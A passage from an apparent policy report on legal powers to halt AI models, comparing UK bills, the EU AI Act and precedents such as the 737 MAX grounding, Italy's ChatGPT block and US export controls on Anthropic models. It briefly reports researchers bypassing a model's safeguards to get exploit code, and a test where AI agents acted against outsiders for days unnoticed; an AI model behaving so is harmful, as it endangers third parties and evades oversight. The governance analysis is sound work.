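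| Limits on users or functions | One function or group of users creates a serious risk | The regulator shows reasonable grounds | A senior official | 90 days, renewable after a review | Tribunal; the limits stay in force meanwhile |
| Suspension | A serious risk that limits would not control | The regulator shows that the flaw probably exists | The regulator's board | 90 days, renewable on new evidence | Tribunal, with a decision in 14 days |
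| Withdrawal | The developer can't or won't repair the flaw | The regulator shows this at a full hearing, to the same standard | The regulator's board | Until the developer proves a repair | Tribunal, which hears all the evidence again |
| Pause in training or internal use | A model has escaped its controls or shown a dangerous new ability | The regulator shows reasonable grounds; the developer then shows that its controls work | The regulator's board | 30 days, renewable by a judge | Closed hearing, to protect secrets |

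The burden of proof shifts from the developer to the regulator when a model is released. Before release, the developer has nearly all the evidence and no customer depends on the model, so it is fair to make the developer show that it has met the limits. After release, a halt takes away something people already use, so the regulator should have to justify it. To pause training, the regulator needs only reasonable grounds at first, because it can see little of what happens inside a company.

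In each case the tribunal should be able to decide whether the regulator read the evidence correctly, which judges in an ordinary judicial review don't do. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, drafted an appeal like this as an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). It would give a company 28 days to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a senior specialist court. The tribunal could hear secret evidence without the company present, with someone appointed to represent the company's interests. But the appeal would cover only penalties and findings that a company had disobeyed an order. A company that obeyed an order but thought it mistaken could still seek only judicial review.

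### Emergency orders

An ordinary order comes after the developer has seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it, which can take weeks. In the UK institute's July test, AI agents acted against outsiders for three days before anyone noticed. A regulator that discovered something similar at a company would have to act before holding a hearing.

One senior official should be able to issue an emergency order, given reasonable grounds to believe that serious harm is imminent. The order should expire quickly in return. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, unless extended for good cause by up to the same length. An AI regulator's emergency order could have the same 14-day limit, with a judge reviewing it within the first three days. If the regulator hadn't gathered the evidence for an ordinary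 order by the time the emergency order expired, the model would go back online.

Renewing a temporary order needs as much care as issuing it. An official who keeps renewing one never has to defend a permanent order, and the developer may lose its customers before it gets a proper hearing.

### How the EU can withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A case would normally go through these steps:

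1. The AI Office learns of a possible problem from a company's documents, an incident report, a complaint or a warning from the Act's scientific panel.
2. It demands information under Article 91. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.
3. It may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.
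4. If talks fail, the Commission tells the provider what it plans to do and why. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond, though in an urgent case the Commission can act first and listen afterwards.
5. The Commission asks the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, usually up to 3% of worldwide turnover.
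7. The provider has about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The decision stays in force meanwhile unless a judge suspends it.

The article sets a vaguer test for the harshest measures than for milder ones. Before the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect an evaluation before a recall, but no court is known to have ruled on this. The article sets no time limit on restrictions.

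Article 93 uses the word "request", and the AI Office cannot shut down a model itself. It can enforce the request only with a fine, and 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days' income. A company that earned most of its money from one model might prefer to pay, at least once. This is a weakness in the Act, but a company is unlikely to plan on exploiting it, because it would be openly breaking the law in one of its largest markets and would probably face further fines.

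The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, so applying the definitions to models takes some interpretation. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also disables what customers already have. The developer of a closed model can do both by turning off its servers. Withdrawing an open-weight model means taking down the official download, and a full recall is impossible.

Delaying a release is harder under the Act. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The AI Office may therefore hear about a dangerous model before its release. But the provider could cite the Act's research exemption and argue that the Commission can't restrict a product that nobody is supplying yet. This argument would matter most for open-weight models.

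### The superintelligence bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has sponsored two proposed powers to halt AI. The broader one is in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft bill to ban superintelligence published by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It would also restrict the development of four skills that could lead to superintelligence: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and designing dangerous technology.

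The draft contains two kinds of halt order, and the home secretary would sign both. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the activity carries a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction can be issued without a breach if one of the four skills has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and the direction is necessary to limit that risk. Disobeying either could mean up to two years in prison.

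The emergency direction has more safeguards than the suspension notice, when it should have fewer. A direction lasts at most six months, and the home secretary must consider whether something less restrictive would work. Each renewal needs a fresh review and a statement to Parliament. A suspension notice has no maximum length and no such conditions. Its trigger is also broad, because the bill treats work designed to materially improve any of the four skills as a step towards superintelligence. A home secretary could probably use the notice against most frontier training in Britain. The draft provides no appeal against either order.

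Six months is also a long time for an emergency measure, perhaps half of a model's commercial life. If a system is clearly able to defeat the police, the home secretary should be able to persuade a judge of the danger within days. That would answer supporters who might argue that a government facing such a system would need longer than a fortnight.

The government does not support the bill. It told MLex that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

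### The emergency shutdown power

Sobel's narrower proposal was an amendment to the cyber bill, backed by Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* described it as a way to close data centres in a large-scale emergency. The full text, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would require a minister, before acting, to have reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

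This threshold is much higher than the one in the superintelligence bill, and the minister can act only once a network is already in trouble. The amendment also covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not apply to a model that a company is still testing in private.

The amendment is better on what happens afterwards. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. A data centre could restart only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another. If officials closed premises or turned off equipment themselves because an operator had disobeyed, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The amendment gives operators no equivalent right to challenge the original direction and sets no limit on how long a shutdown could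 last.

In September Clement-Jones took up the idea in the House of Lords, also as an amendment to the cyber bill. He wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and, if necessary, data centres, and called these powers a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). A spokesperson argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument, saying Britons would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligence built in the United States (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

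This objection is strong against relying on a national switch to prevent a global catastrophe, but much weaker against using one to stop local harm. If an AI agent is misrouting ambulances in Leeds, turning it off there helps even if it keeps running in California.

The government seems to accept some of this, because it had tabled its own amendments to the same bill that would let ministers order an essential business to stop using a particular supplier. UK Parliament lists these as "vendor-related directions". A minister must consider that the supplier's product could create a risk to national security and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The order can require the business to remove or disable the product, even if the supplier is foreign and provides the service from abroad. With enough of these orders, a minister could keep an American model out of every British hospital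 and power station without giving its developer any instruction.

The table compares these powers. The three British proposals were not known to be law by early December 2026.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None stated | EU courts |
| Superintelligence bill: suspension notice | Actual or likely breach, and a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Home secretary | Set in each notice, with no maximum | No appeal clause |
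| Superintelligence bill: emergency direction | A dangerous skill poses a material risk to national security | Home secretary | Six months, renewable | No appeal clause |
| Sobel's amendment to the cyber bill | AI has helped to compromise a network, with catastrophic risk | A minister | None stated | High Court, if officials step in to enforce |
| Government's vendor-related directions | A supplier's product could threaten national security | A minister | None stated | No appeal on the evidence against the direction itself |

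### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help a regulator choose between orders. Suppose a model on sale has a flaw that criminals might use to disable payment systems, and that such an attack would cost the country £10 billion. The figures here are invented. Suspending the model would cost £50 million and avert half of the expected harm, since some criminals would find another tool. Restricting it to vetted customers would cost £5 million and avert 30%.

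Let *p* be the probability that the harm happens if nobody acts. The expected cost of each choice is:

- do nothing: *p* × £10 billion
- restrict: £5 million + 0.7 × *p* × £10 billion
- suspend: £50 million + 0.5 × *p* × £10 billion

Restriction costs £5 million and averts harm worth 0.3 × *p* × £10 billion, or £3 billion × *p*, so its benefit exceeds its cost when *p* is above about 0.17%. Suspension costs £45 million more than restriction and averts a further £2 billion × *p*, so it is better only when *p* is above 2.25%.

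| Probability of the harm | Do nothing | Restrict | Suspend | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £10 million | £12 million | £55 million | Do nothing |
| 1.5% | £150 million | £110 million | £125 million | Restrict |
| 5% | £500 million | £355 million | £300 million | Suspend |

At 1.5%, suspension is better than doing nothing but worse than restriction. A minister who could only suspend the model or leave it running would therefore suspend it, which would cost £15 million more than restricting it. This is a good reason to give a regulator several kinds of order.

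The calculation also affects the standard of proof. If the regulator had to show that the harm would probably happen, it could not act until *p* passed 50%, more than 20 times the level that justifies suspension. The law should instead require proof of the flaw, which testers can demonstrate, and treat the chance of disaster as a matter of judgement.

### What the sum leaves out

Nobody can measure *p* to within a fraction of a percent. Suppose testers think it equally likely that *p* is 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, so suspension is the better choice, at an expected cost of £177.5 million. But if a few days of testing could first show which figure is right, the regulator would do nothing at 0.1% and suspend at 5%, for an average expected cost of £155 million. Testing first is therefore worth up to £22.5 million, provided the harm doesn't happen in the meantime, and a short emergency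 order can give the regulator time to do it.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the loss were £100 billion, both thresholds would fall to a tenth of their value, and the regulator would suspend the model at a probability of 0.225%. Any order could be justified this way by assuming a large enough disaster, so the regulator should have to explain how the harm would happen, not just how bad it would be.

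Money is also a poor measure of some of what is at stake. A suspension might delay a cancer diagnosis, and the £50 million may not include that. The developer and its customers pay for the suspension, while most of the harm it is meant to prevent would fall on other people. People may also reasonably refuse even a small risk of catastrophe when the calculation favours accepting it.

Finally, the calculation leaves out how long the suspension lasts. A two-week suspension and a six-month one would not both cost £50 million. Customers may switch to a less safe model after a few days and never come back, so the cost can keep rising after the benefit has ended.

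### Copied weights, foreign developers and dependent users

An order against an open-weight model loses most of its value once people have downloaded the weights. If suspension averted 5% of the harm in the example instead of half, *p* would have to be above 10%, rather than 1%, for suspension to be better than doing nothing. The regulator could still order hosting sites to take down the weights, cloud companies to stop running the model, and essential businesses to stop using it. These steps would stop most careless use, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who already had a copy and could rent a computer to run it.

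Foreign developers are out of reach for a different reason. Under the superintelligence bill, an activity is an offence only if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in Britain. That would probably cover research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters but not a training run in Texas. The clause the government tabled in October would, as Smith explains, apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, but a company with no staff or property in Britain could ignore a British fine. Britain's leverage is mainly over customers, so the vendor-related directions may prove more useful than a shutdown power aimed at developers.

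The same dependence also lets a foreign government halt models that people in Britain use. When the US government took two leading models offline in June 2026, their British users had no say, and a British halt power would not change that. The headline on Kelly's article, that a kill switch "only solves half the problem", refers to this reliance on foreign technology.

Hospitals and businesses that rely on a model could suffer more from a sudden halt than from the flaw that prompted it. Closing a data centre would be worse, since the same building may hold patient records and run payment systems that have nothing to do with AI. A regulator should turn off the AI system first and close the building only if that fails.

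Planning can prevent some of the damage. Sobel's amendment would make data centres install the equipment needed for a safe shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. The vendor-related directions must allow reasonable time for any action they require. An AI law could also require hospitals and other essential services to keep a fallback, such as an older model or trained staff, and let them continue low-risk uses during a suspension. Without fallbacks, a regulator would find the most widely used models the hardest to halt, whatever its legal powers.

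### Error

A regulator with good tests would still halt many harmless models. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous flaw. A test catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the other 980. If the regulator halted all 67 flagged models, 73% of the halts would be mistakes.

Those mistakes might still be worth making. If a dangerous model had a one-in-ten chance of causing the £10 billion loss, a flagged model's chance would be about 2.7%, just high enough to justify suspension. But the regulator should retest quickly. If a second test were equally accurate and made its errors independently, about 87% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. The tests' errors need to be independent because the regulator would learn very little from running the same flawed test twice.

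Developers could also receive compensation for mistaken orders. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 let local authorities suspend sales of goods they suspected of being unsafe, for up to six months. If the goods broke no safety rule and the trader was not at fault, the authority had to pay compensation. The same rule could deter an AI regulator from acting, since one £50 million claim would take three-quarters of the UK institute's annual funding. The Treasury should pay instead, and only when the regulator had no reasonable grounds for its order.

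### Delay

A slow regulator can do harm with or without the power to halt deployments, and the law has to specify what happens if testing isn't finished by the deadline. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 for a US federal law would require government testing before release, but the testers could not block a launch, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed the deadline. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement is only as strong as the testers' capacity. A developer would gain from an understaffed regulator. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. Under that rule, an understaffed regulator could hold up safe models for months if developers had to wait for a result.

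If the regulator misses its deadline, the fairest default depends on whether a mistake is reversible. The developer of a closed model could launch to a limited number of customers, because a later order would still stop the deployment. An open-weight release cannot be undone, so it should wait, but a judge could end the wait if the delay is only because the regulator is slow.

### Political abuse

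A minister would sign every British order described here. That makes someone answerable to Parliament, but it also lets a politician switch off a company's main product, perhaps because they dislike its owner or what its chatbot tells voters. It would be safer for an independent regulator's board to sign, with ministers free to ask publicly for an order.

The law should also list the harms that can justify a halt, and opinions should not be among them. The superintelligence bill makes a start. Its definition of a model's ability to manipulate people excludes persuading them to express views that human rights law protects.

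Secrecy would make abuse much harder to detect. Under the vendor-related directions, ministers could forbid a business from revealing that it had received an order, and could withhold their reasons from the business on national security grounds. They would have to report the total number of orders to Parliament every year and publish a notice of each one, but could leave anything sensitive out of the notice. When the reasons for an order have to stay secret, a judge and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, should receive them in full within days.

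A minister can also abuse the power by not using it, leaving a dangerous model on sale because its developer is a friend or a large investor. Judges are poorly placed to correct this because there is no order to challenge. A duty to answer the testers' warnings in writing, like the one the US Department of Transportation owes the NTSB, would at least make the minister give reasons.

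## What happened when authorities halted systems

Governments have halted aircraft, chatbots and driverless cars, and in June 2026 the US government took two frontier models offline. Authorities usually took hours or days to issue the orders, but they spent longer beforehand deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Some companies then had to guess what would end the halt.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

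A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon suspected software that could push the plane's nose down if one sensor was faulty. On 7 November the US regulator, the FAA, told airlines to give pilots clearer instructions for this emergency, but let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A month later, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency considered the risk tolerable for the few months it would take to finish the new software.

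On 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, because both aircraft were new and both had crashed soon after take-off. By 12 March the EU and many other countries had done the same, but the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the model on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and wreckage linked the two flights. The FAA's emergency order, which US law let it issue without a hearing first, stopped American airlines from flying the plane anywhere and everyone else from flying it in American airspace.

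The FAA acted three days after the second crash but 135 days after the first. China's regulator thought the resemblance between the crashes was enough to justify a temporary halt, while the FAA wanted data pointing to a common cause. The FAA's standard would be sensible for a permanent ban but was too high for a temporary one, especially since the agency already had its analysts' estimate. Boeing had misled the FAA about the software, which explains part of the mistake, but the FAA had produced the estimate itself.

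The FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. Boeing had to install new software and separate some wiring, and airlines had to train their pilots in simulators. The original order listed none of these conditions, because in March 2019 nobody knew how much was wrong. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

EU data protection law lets Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restrict or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante has no special powers over AI models, but this power can halt a chatbot, which can't work without processing what its users type.

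On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an urgent order telling OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children out. OpenAI responded by blocking the whole service in Italy.

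The Garante published its conditions on 11 April. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, and ask users their age. It had until the end of May to submit a plan for stronger age checks. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with some work unfinished. This was a sensible way to end a halt, because the regulator required some fixes before ChatGPT returned and allowed more time for others.

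The formal investigation took much longer. The Garante announced a fine of €15 million in December 2024, almost 20 months after ChatGPT's return. OpenAI said it would appeal. An emergency order can therefore end long before anyone has settled whether the company broke the law.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from the software site GitHub to estimate that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. They also found increased use of tools for getting around the block. Few businesses had built ChatGPT into their daily work at the time.

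The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but achieved less. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data the company's chatbot collected and whether the company stored that data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but some people could still reach the website.

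DeepSeek's model weights also remained free to download, but this posed little privacy risk because running the model on one's own computer sends no data to China. As of early December 2026, the Garante's order had no known end date. DeepSeek did cooperate with a different Italian authority, which closed a consumer-protection case after the company offered clearer warnings about false answers.

### Cruise and Waymo in California

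California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has halted two driverless taxi companies, three years apart and under different powers. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were blocking emergency crews and stopping dead at junctions. The DMV could then only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It thought both too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

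On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise did not show it footage of the dragging when they met the next day, but Cruise disputed this. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise could still test its cars with a human at the wheel.

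Cruise never got its driverless permits back, so a formally temporary suspension turned out to be permanent. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The suspension wasn't the only cause, since the business had already spent billions of dollars and other regulators had also lost trust in Cruise over the video dispute.

In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it reduce the size of a fleet, limit its hours, bar it from certain roads or weather, or require a human driver. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that shows it has fixed the problem.

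Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, soon gave the DMV reason to use them. In April its cars drove past closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, and similar incidents followed in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo stopped its freeway trips and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, warned that a car might "drive at speed in freeway construction zones". Waymo resumed freeway trips in late July with new software.

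Then, in November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another seemed to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* dates both incidents to the same week as the order, so the DMV took about three days at most to act. The DMV called the freeway trips an "imminent hazard", which is one of the grounds for action in its rules. Inside Global Tech points out that the rules also let the DMV act on an "unreasonable risk" but don't define that phrase.

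The cars kept running on city streets, so the main effect on passengers was slower trips. Waymo also stopped its freeway trips in other states, though only five of its 13 areas had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed for, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can prepare tests for the first two, but the DMV could keep adding requirements under "other situations".

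### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone.

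The letter applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several older models, including its own and OpenAI's, could do the same. If so, the technique added almost nothing to the existing danger. This account comes from the company that wanted the order lifted, but the government has offered little to counter it.

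The legal basis was also uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The government has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. This letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries but covered foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access.

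Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model to the finished version of a program, which a determined expert can partly reverse-engineer. Under export rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though it may reveal something about the source code. The department's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on many of another model's answers, so access can give away some of the technology. This concern is serious, and Anthropic itself has complained of such copying, but the argument does not appear in the letter.

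An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sent the blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

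### The request to OpenAI

Meanwhile two White House offices had asked OpenAI, for security reasons, to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the model had abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

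A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official denied this, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that an executive order of 2 June barred compulsory licensing. Both accounts can be accurate, because OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request but had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A request like this can restrict a company as effectively as an order, but it gives the company no decision to appeal.

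Both companies complained that the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems it had found, according to Claims Journal. Within weeks the White House was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry.

### Speed

The table compares the cases as of early December 2026.

| Halt | Power used | From evidence to action | Scope | Conditions for return | Outcome |
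|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA emergency order | 135 days from the first crash; 3 from the second | US airlines and US airspace | None at first; later new software, wiring and training | Lifted after 616 days |
| ChatGPT in Italy | EU data protection law | 10 days from the data leak | Data of people in Italy | Published 12 days after the order | Back after 29 days; fine followed |
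| DeepSeek in Italy | EU data protection law | 2 days from the first questions | Data of people in Italy | Not established | No known end |
| Cruise | California permit rules | 22 days from the crash; 11 from the full video | All its driverless cars in the state | Satisfy the DMV | Permits never restored |
| Waymo | California's April 2026 rules | About 3 days at most; nearly 6 months from similar incidents | Driverless cars on freeways | Proof that the cars handle roadworks and other hazards | No known end |
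| Anthropic | Export-control letter | 3 days from launch; date of the evidence not established | Foreign nationals, in practice everyone | None stated | Lifted after 18 days |
| OpenAI | None; a request | Before launch | All but about 20 companies | None published | General release 13 days later |

The fastest orders rested on very different evidence. California acted within days in November because it had been watching the same fault since the spring, and new incidents showed that Waymo's repair hadn't worked. The Commerce Department acted just as quickly on a single report, without giving Anthropic a chance to respond to it. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

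These cases can't show how often a quick halt prevents harm. Nobody knows whether a Waymo car would have hit a construction worker, or whether criminals would have used the Amazon researchers' technique. The sample also omits every case in which an authority considered a halt and decided against it, except the months before the second 737 MAX crash. The deaths in that crash are enough to justify acting on incomplete evidence when the halt is short and the harm could be large.

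### Partial halts and the way back

California offers the clearest comparison because its DMV dealt with the same kind of company both with and without the power to impose partial restrictions. In August 2023 it had to bargain with Cruise over a smaller fleet, and after the crash in October it stopped every driverless car the company ran in the state. In 2026 it could remove Waymo from only the roads where the problem occurred. The companies' conduct also differed, however. The DMV had accused Cruise of misleading it, and might have suspended the company completely even if it had had partial powers.

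The Anthropic order could have been narrower too. The eventual fix sent certain cyber requests to an older, weaker model and left everything else as before. A regulator with graded powers could have ordered a cruder version on 12 June, sending every cyber request to that model until Anthropic had built a better filter. This would have hurt security teams, but people using Fable 5 to draft contracts or plan lessons would have kept it.

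Published conditions did not make halts shorter. ChatGPT returned after 29 days under a published list of requirements, while Anthropic's models returned after 18 days without one. But a published list limits what an authority can ask for in return. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and a large amount of computing power. It may have offered all of this freely, and some of the cooperation began before the order. Without published conditions, though, outsiders can't tell which promises fixed the safety problem and which were made to get the models back.

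### Acting without a standing procedure

Officials in Washington had no AI law that fitted the case, so they used an export law. It let them act quickly, and few people would have objected to the 90-minute deadline if the flaw had let amateurs attack power stations. A government with no standing procedure may have to use a poorly suited legal power or none at all.

The poor fit caused much of the damage, however. Export law regulates foreigners, so the order made nationality the test, although an American criminal could have used the same technique. Anthropic couldn't apply that test, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. The company complied but objected to the lack of a procedure. Even with its own model offline, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

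Italy also had no AI regulator in 2023, yet the Garante did better using data protection law. It was an established authority with published powers, and it explained its order and dealt with OpenAI publicly. But the law limited what it could demand. The Garante could require an age check because children's data was involved, but it had no obvious way to act on a model that helped people attack computer systems but didn't misuse anyone's personal data.

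### Where the likeness to AI models breaks down

Partial halts will be less precise for general-purpose models than for cars, and users will find ways around them. Airlines know where each grounded aircraft is, and California can see whether a Waymo car is on a freeway. The boundary between safe and dangerous uses of a model is less clear, since asking it to find a flaw in a program may be the first step in repairing the program or in attacking it. Anthropic's new filter blocked some ordinary debugging for this reason.

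Harm from an AI model can also be harder to trace. Investigators could compare two crashes of the same aircraft, and the DMV could count cars in construction zones, but if a model helps a criminal write an attack, the victim may never learn which model it was. An AI regulator will therefore have to act on test results more often than on accidents, as the Commerce Department did, and argue about how serious those results are.

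Halting an AI model is harder to justify when other models have the same dangerous ability, because the halt then mostly punishes the model's honest users. According to Anthropic, someone who wanted to use Fable 5 to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report could have used the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 instead. No American order could withdraw that model. Grounding the 737 MAX did not raise this problem, because its passengers moved to planes that regulators still considered safe.

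## Citizens' assemblies: how they work and what they have changed

The officials who halted these planes, cars and AI models decided, without consulting the public, how much risk it should bear. A citizens' assembly is one way to consult the public. Ireland held one before it legalised abortion, and since 2024 organisers in several countries have held similar meetings on AI. There is little sign so far that any government has changed its plans because of the AI meetings.

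### The method

Assemblies vary in size, but *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes using them to govern personal data, gives a range of about 30 to 200 members. The process usually has five steps:

1. Organisers send invitations to thousands of people chosen at random.
2. They hold a second lottery among those who accept, arranged so that the members resemble the population in age, sex, education, region and similar traits.
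3. Members study the evidence. They read a briefing, hear from experts and interest groups, and question them.
4. Members discuss the options in small groups, where a facilitator keeps to the subject and makes sure quieter people get to speak.
5. Members draft recommendations, vote on them and send a report to whoever called the assembly.

An open consultation mostly attracts people who already have strong views or are paid to represent their employers' views. Selecting members by lottery reaches people who would never have written in, but organisers also have to make it practical for them to take part. Belgium's 2024 panel on AI paid each member €320, arranged childcare and offered hotel rooms to members who lived far from Brussels, according to the organisers' report, published by Missions Publiques. Of the 60 members, 57 stayed to the end.

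### What a lottery can and can't do

If organisers picked 100 people purely at random and all of them came, a minority making up 2% of the population would have about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of having nobody in the room. It would have only about a 60% chance of having two or more members present, so that nobody has to speak for the whole group alone.

Votes in a group this size are also imprecise. If half the population supports a proposal, the result in a random group of 100 will fall within about 10 percentage points of 50% in 19 cases out of 20 (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.098). A vote of 55 to 45 is therefore weak evidence of what the country would decide. Quadrupling the group to 400 would only halve the margin, and 400 people are too many for a single conversation.

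A random draw can also be lopsided, which is one reason to balance the sample. About one in 18 groups of 100 would have at least 60 men or at least 60 women. If organisers cared about five independent traits that each split the population evenly, as sex does, about a quarter of groups would be this lopsided on at least one of them.

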